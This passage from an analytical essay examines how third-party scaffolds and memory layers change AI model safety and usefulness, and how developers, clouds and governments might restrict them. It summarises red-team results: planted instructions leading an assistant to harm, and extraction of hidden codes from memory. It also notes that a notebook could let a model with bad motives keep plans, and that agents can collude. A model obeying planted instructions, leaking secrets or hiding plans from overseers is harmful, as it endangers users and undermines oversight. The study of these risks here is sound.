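Scientific scaffolds vary just as much. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five research agents. With plain requests and three attempts at each, GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 2%, and its accuracy on difficult science questions was 62%. Inside STELLA, harmful answers stayed at 2% and accuracy rose to 76%. Inside Biomni, harmful answers rose to 24% and accuracy to 70%. Inside DrugAgent, harmful answers rose to 72% and accuracy fell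 to 28%. Of these three agents, the most accurate was also the safest, but Biomni made the model both more accurate and more likely to give harmful answers.

With the newer GPT-6 Luna, none of the five agents increased harmful answers to plain requests, but DrugAgent cut the model's explicit refusals from 46% to 9%. Some of the harmful requests may have failed because the answers were poor, and Lee and colleagues warn that this protection is unlikely to last as models improve. They also switched off STELLA's memory in an exploratory test in which an attacker kept rewording the requests. Harmful answers became slightly more common, so memory doesn't seem to have caused that agent's failures.

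*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, with and without three ordinary scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average, lowering the safety score by less than a point. The third, which split each question among several calls, lowered it by 7.3 points. The splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so some of this drop may reflect a change in the test rather than in the models' safety. The effects also varied widely between models. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 became more flattering by 16.8 points, while Llama 4 became less flattering by 18.8.

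Third-party frameworks for personal assistants also differ in how often the model does harm, though by less. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that planted instructions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do harm in 40.0% to 48.6% of cases, depending on which of three frameworks it ran in.

A third-party scaffold can also make a model safer without making it much less useful. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a scaffold that has the model reason separately about safety and makes refusal one of its available actions. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%, and still completed 93% and 99% of the harmless ones, respectively. The initial refusal rate was unusually low because the original setup gave the models no way to refuse, so the same changes would help less in a scaffold that already allows refusals.

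### Usefulness and harm measured together

To compare the shares of harm (h) and usefulness (v) that a scaffold restores, a test must measure both with the same memory. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on 500 sets of past chats. They measured how often the agent answered questions that depended on earlier chats, and how often it revealed one of the hidden codes to someone trying to extract it.

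Storing users' messages in full helped both kinds of questioner. When Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, received six stored pieces of text instead of one, correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and leaks of the codes rose from 47% to about 90%. Storing only key facts about the user reduced leaks much more than it reduced correct answers. Averaged over different amounts of retrieved text, leaks fell from 73% to 29%, while correct answers fell from 57% to 52%.

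Suppose that the full messages stand in for the developer's memory and the key facts for an outsider's substitute. Without any memory, the model couldn't reveal a random code, so:

h = 0.29 / 0.73 ≈ 0.40

Some answers would be right even without memory. If b is that share, then:

v = (0.52 − b) / (0.57 − b)

The value of v is 0.91 if b is zero and 0.55 if b is 0.46, the score with a single piece of stored text. Since b is probably below 0.46, usefulness probably returns faster than this particular harm.

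The results may be less favourable with real secrets. A summary leaves out details like random codes, but the software would probably keep an employee's illness or home address because these are key personal facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using codes made leaks easy to identify but sacrificed some realism.

PersistBench also tested a more selective scaffold, in which a second model chose which memories to pass on. Leakage between topics, meaning inappropriate use of unrelated memories, fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a relevant memory rose from 19% to 27%. The filter therefore kept about 90% of the useful recall and 62% of the leakage. Flattery hardly changed, so the filter improved the trade-off between usefulness and harm for leakage but worsened it for flattery.

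A very strict filter has much the same effect as the nightly wipe. When the software passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, unrelated memories stopped causing trouble and flattery fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed on 97% of the questions that required a memory.

None of these studies compared a third party's memory with the developer's on both harm and usefulness, so none can be used to calculate h and v for a real restriction. A suitable experiment would give one model the same month of work with no memory, with the developer's memory and with a third party's, and would include some harmful requests. The existing tests are also much shorter than the jobs people want long-running assistants to do. Wei and colleagues mention a study that documented 11 cases of failure among OpenClaw assistants in a live laboratory. Such case studies can reveal unexpected problems,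 but they can't show whether harm returns faster than usefulness.

### What a notebook leaves out

Outside memory doesn't restore every hazard. Only the office manager's own assistant reads her notebook, so a bad lesson in it can't spread to other customers, as it could if a developer kept one memory for all of them. This protection would disappear if a memory company pooled lessons from many customers, which it might do to make its product learn faster.

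Unlike training, a notebook also doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the file undoes its effect on the model. Shao and colleagues found that open-weight models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. In one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which left the model less safe than before the self-training.

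A notebook does not supply the motives that a model might acquire from training on long-term reward, but it could give a model that already has such motives a place to keep its plans.

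## Whether a developer or a government can withhold the substitute too

A developer that wants its nightly wipe to remain effective could try to block outside software from its model. Anthropic partly did this in 2026, for reasons unrelated to memory, and the dispute that followed gives some idea of how far a developer can go.

### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

Anthropic sells access to Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, between $20 and $200 for individuals, to use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code. Programmers can instead pay per token to use the API, which lets other software call the model. Many people had connected outside scaffolds to their subscriptions because this was much cheaper than using the API. One user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

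In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools, including the coding agent OpenCode, from running on its subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the main reason was technical instability. Outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and users tended to blame the model when a tool failed. Anthropic's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company said it was reversing those bans. Outside tools could still use Anthropic's models through the paid API.

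On 4 April Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering use of OpenClaw, the assistant that wakes itself on a timer, and the company announced that it would extend the change to other outside harnesses. Subscribers could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid for what they used. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee, and refunds to those who wanted to leave. In an email that firloop posted on the forum Hacker News (*Tell HN*), Anthropic blamed "an outsized strain on our systems". Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

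Some of the strain came from poor use of caching. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, Anthropic's service can reuse the computing it has already done on that text. Anthropic's own tools were built to take advantage of this, but many outside tools were not, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). A memory layer that puts different notes at the top of every input would have the same problem, because the service would have to process everything after the notes again.

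Some commenters on Hacker News doubted this explanation. They pointed out that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, and that Claude Code could also run in a loop or on a schedule. Others replied that a flat fee works only if most people stay well below their limits, and someone running an agent day and night does not. Either way, Anthropic sold long runs itself, so it was not trying to withhold them.

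OpenAI instead let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 2 May. It had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026) put the total price at $23 a month, including $3 for a hosting service, and estimated that the same use would cost hundreds of dollars through OpenAI's API. It interpreted the decision as a bet that enough of OpenClaw's 3.2 million users would subscribe to cover the cost of the extra computing.

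Anthropic changed course the same month, announcing that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on their plan. They would spend it at API prices and lose whatever they did not use. Many users saw this as a cut. The YouTuber Theo Browne estimated that people who used certain outside tools would get 25 times less for their money. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that some users who complained said they were moving to Codex, and that OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of it.

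The separate credits never took effect because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day they were due. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that use through third-party apps still counts towards ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still bars other developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending users' requests through those users' plans, and directs them to the API.

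### Restricting alone

Anthropic had one of the most sought-after models for programming and still could not sustain even a price increase for outside agents, which is discouraging for a developer that hopes to withhold a capability on its own. OpenCode's creator announced a partnership with OpenAI almost as soon as the January block began. The code editor Zed lets users sign in with a ChatGPT account. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* recommends the API for shared automation but also lists subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Nobody appears to have published how many customers switched, and Anthropic did not say why it paused the credits, so competition is a likely but unproven explanation.

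Customers can weaken a restriction by switching to another developer's model, even if nobody builds a scaffold. Suppose a developer withholds memory, a rival sells an equally capable model that has it, and customers who account for 40% of the expected harm move to the rival. The restriction then provides at most 60% of its original protection. The customers most likely to move are those who need memory most, including a fraudster running a month-long scheme.

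Raising the price of a substitute also deters harmless users more than criminals. A hobbyist who runs an assistant for fun may stop when the bill rises from $20 to $300, but someone who expects to steal $50,000 will pay it. In the earlier arithmetic, the price rise lowers v, the recovered share of usefulness, more than h, the recovered share of harm, which makes the trade-off worse for the remaining users.

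A developer can go further and refuse a company all access. VentureBeat reports that in June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool, less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all of the capacity it supplied directly. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Both were commercial disputes with companies that Anthropic could easily identify. The office manager is harder to identify because her program uses her own account and sends only text. To enforce the wipe against her, the developer would have to recognise that the paragraph at the top of her input came from yesterday's session and not from a colleague.

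### Reasoning that outsiders can carry but not read

A developer has much more control over native state. Claude's service returns it to the outsider's software in encrypted blocks, which the software sends back with the next message. *Preserved thinking* describes a check that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Before the model can use an old block, the service confirms that everything before it is unchanged, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If anything differs, the service returns an error or, if the software's maker prefers, drops the block and lets the model answer without it.

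The check applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November. For several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August. With some models, including Fable 5.2, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

Anthropic says it aims to prevent distillation. It argues that rivals who train on Claude's reasoning can copy its abilities without its safeguards. That is a safety reason, but it is unrelated to withholding memory.

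The check still favours Anthropic's own products. People who use Claude Code don't have to do anything, but if an outside scaffold replaces the office assistant's earlier messages with a summary when the context window fills up, as MemGPT does, the reasoning blocks after the summary no longer match what came before them. The model then loses that reasoning unless the scaffold's maker changes the design. Anthropic expects outside summarising to be the most common reason that software needs changes, and it offers its own summarising service as a replacement.

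Outside software can adapt, as OpenClaw has: it now leaves the earlier text alone and adds any new instructions at the end. Moving a conversation to another model is harder. For example, according to Anthropic's technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the service leaves that reasoning out when a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 can use its old reasoning again if the conversation moves back.

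Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* criticises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for returning reasoning in forms that customers can store and replay but cannot inspect or use with another company's model. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest, since the article promotes Otari, its own software for managing models from different companies. But Anthropic's documentation confirms the main facts about Claude, so that interest is more reason to doubt the article's proposed solution than its description of the problem.

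These measures don't stop a scaffold from using its own notes. It can open a new conversation with the notes at the top and no old reasoning, which leaves the service no reasoning blocks to check. Even if the developer refused to carry any reasoning between calls, the scaffold would still have its text file. The developer can therefore withhold only the advantage that native state has over good notes. That advantage was large when GPT-6 Astra had only its own notes in ARC Prize's games, but a full log and code tools would probably narrow it. A text log also doesn't have to be expensive. According to Strands Agents, the PRO-LONG researchers found that their log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores.

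Encrypting Claude's reasoning does more to hinder oversight than to prevent memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers see at most a summary of the reasoning, never the original. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he looked for the reasoning in his own logs and found a 600-character code with no text. If the office manager hired an auditor to find out why the assistant chose a particular removal company, the auditor would have the emails, the notes and perhaps a summary. The auditor could not even load the old reasoning into the same model from an unlinked account and ask about it. Anthropic considers this a privacy benefit, because a leaked transcript does not expose the reasoning inside it.

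Encrypted reasoning also complicates deletion. If the manager wants to remove a remark about a colleague's illness from the history, Anthropic advises deleting every block of reasoning after the remark first appears, since any of them might repeat it. With a text file, she could delete the one line and search for copies. Anthropic's method is thorough, but the assistant loses everything else it had worked out since then.

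### Testing with scaffolds before release

A developer that cannot stop others from using scaffolds with its model can still test what scaffolds add before it releases the model. In guidelines from 2024, METR recommended that evaluators give a model the best scaffold available, which should at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. By this standard, a test of the office assistant should include a notebook even if the developer's product has none.

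METR's evaluators would then sort the remaining failures. If a small fix would work on almost any task, they make it or count the run as a success. For example, a model might submit an answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. If there is no obvious fix, they try to find one on a set of practice tasks, and any such failure in the final test still counts as a failure. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For instance, a summary can be too short to be useful or so long that it fills the context window. Evaluators may patch such cases or try to solve them on the practice tasks.

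The hardest part is deciding which problems have no obvious fix. METR included a memory problem among these, the difficulty of compressing everything a long task requires into the context window. Two years later, PRO-LONG avoided much of that difficulty in the ARC-AGI-3 games by using a searchable text file. It also used far better models, so METR may have been right about the models of 2024. But even an evaluator who followed the guidelines carefully could mistake a missing scaffold for a limit of the model.

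METR also wanted evaluators to state that they did not expect another team to do much better, and ideally wanted a second team to try. A second team's attempt would be a good test of any restriction on memory, particularly if that team came from a company that sells memory layers. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### Rules for developers and for scaffold builders

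Governments have mostly regulated the companies that train models. Goemans and colleagues cite legislation from the European Union, New York and California that focuses on how frontier developers build and release models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for monitoring after release, when most third-party scaffolds appear.

Goemans and colleagues point out that laws on product liability, negligence, data protection and consumer protection often make companies that sell scaffolds responsible for managing risks. If the notebook company leaked forty employees' home addresses, it could not excuse itself by saying that somebody else had trained the model. But these laws mostly concern harm from the company's own product, so they are a poor way to find out whether a memory layer has undone a safety measure on another company's model.

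Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone whose system is much more capable than the model inside it should test and safeguard that system, much as frontier developers do with their models. Frontier developers could help by publishing what their tests covered and where those tests fell short. But the companies that should do this are hard to find among the huge number of language apps, legal assistants and customer service bots that add nothing dangerous. Memory layers make the search even harder. Mem0 and Zep sell storage and search, which look harmless on their own, and a different company or the customer may supply the loop that turns a model with memory into an agent that runs for a month.

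### More testing, and more places to look

The same researchers would first improve what developers already do. Before release, developers could work with rivals, outside testers and national authorities to build stronger test scaffolds, though even a good test team will not think of everything that millions of users try. After release, they could share information about threats as well as retesting their models, though a retest comes only after somebody has published a new technique. Forecasting might give earlier warning. It looks most promising for gains from extra computing, which follow fairly regular trends, but inventions such as new scaffolds are harder to predict.

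A government could also regulate whole organisations. It could require a company to have a safety committee and channels for reporting problems, or to review any new scaffold that gives a model unexpected abilities. Stricter rules would require registration or a licence. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences may protect established companies from competition, and that paperwork can replace real caution. Rules for companies also have little effect on a project like OpenClaw, whose code anyone can download and change.

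Rules could instead apply to the agents. They could require each agent to carry an identifier, so that a bank or supplier could tell who was responsible for it, and set fixed limits on what it could access. An identifier would work quite well for the office assistant, since the firm's bank can refuse payments from an unidentified agent whatever software runs it. It would do much less to stop an agent that impersonates a human supplier by email, because the fraudster running it will leave the identifier off. Goemans and colleagues also want tests in which many agents interact, since agents can collude or interfere with each other in ways that testing a single model would not reveal.

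Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that most models run on, could watch for misuse in three ways. They could verify who their customers are, though critics say this is incompatible with privacy rules. They could have software scan some customers' activity for signs of serious misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Large-scale scanning may be illegal and too expensive, however, and scanning confidential workloads would require better privacy technology. They could also look for unusual surges in computing use, although a dangerous project may not use enough to stand out. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. A suspicious scan result that coincided with a surge might justify looking at a customer's records, unless the activity fitted their known business.

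A memory scaffold would be very hard for such a system to detect. MAKER's million-move puzzle took more than three million calls, which might have attracted attention, but the office assistant makes only a few calls an hour, as would a fraudster who wrote to a dozen victims a day.

This many partial measures could reasonably be criticized for spreading effort too thinly. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the obstacles may be insurmountable, but they argue that if governments wait for model-level measures to fail before preparing alternatives, they will have nothing ready. They also recommend making society more resilient, for example by having synthetic DNA companies screen their orders. Such measures work regardless of which model or scaffold a criminal uses, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can control the scaffold.

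### When there is no supplier

Nearly all of these measures depend on someone being able to refuse service. With an open-weight model, the user can run both the model and the scaffold on her own computer, so no developer can close her account or encrypt the model's reasoning. Axios reported that some OpenClaw users began exploring models they could run themselves after Anthropic's change in April.

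In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones. That gap limits how long a restriction on a proprietary model can protect anyone, even if the developer blocks every scaffold. If the gap is eight months, a developer that withholds memory from its newest model has at most eight months before people can download a model of similar ability and add memory with a scaffold.

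Scaffolds can shorten the time an open-weight model takes to catch up with a restricted one. If a good log and a set of code tools improve the open-weight model as much as five months of ordinary progress would, it catches up after three months instead of eight. The more successfully the developer keeps scaffolds away from its own model, the more this comparison favours the open one.

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so many users would have to rent it, and a cloud company could in principle turn them away. Being refused would hinder someone who needed a very large model for weeks, but not someone whose scheme needed only a small model that could read its notes and write a convincing email.

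Open weights help oversight in one way, because whoever runs the model can read all of its written reasoning and store its internal state. An auditor could then examine parts of the office assistant's work that a proprietary service would return encrypted. But access to the weights also lets a malicious user train away the model's refusals, and no later rule can recall the copies people already have.
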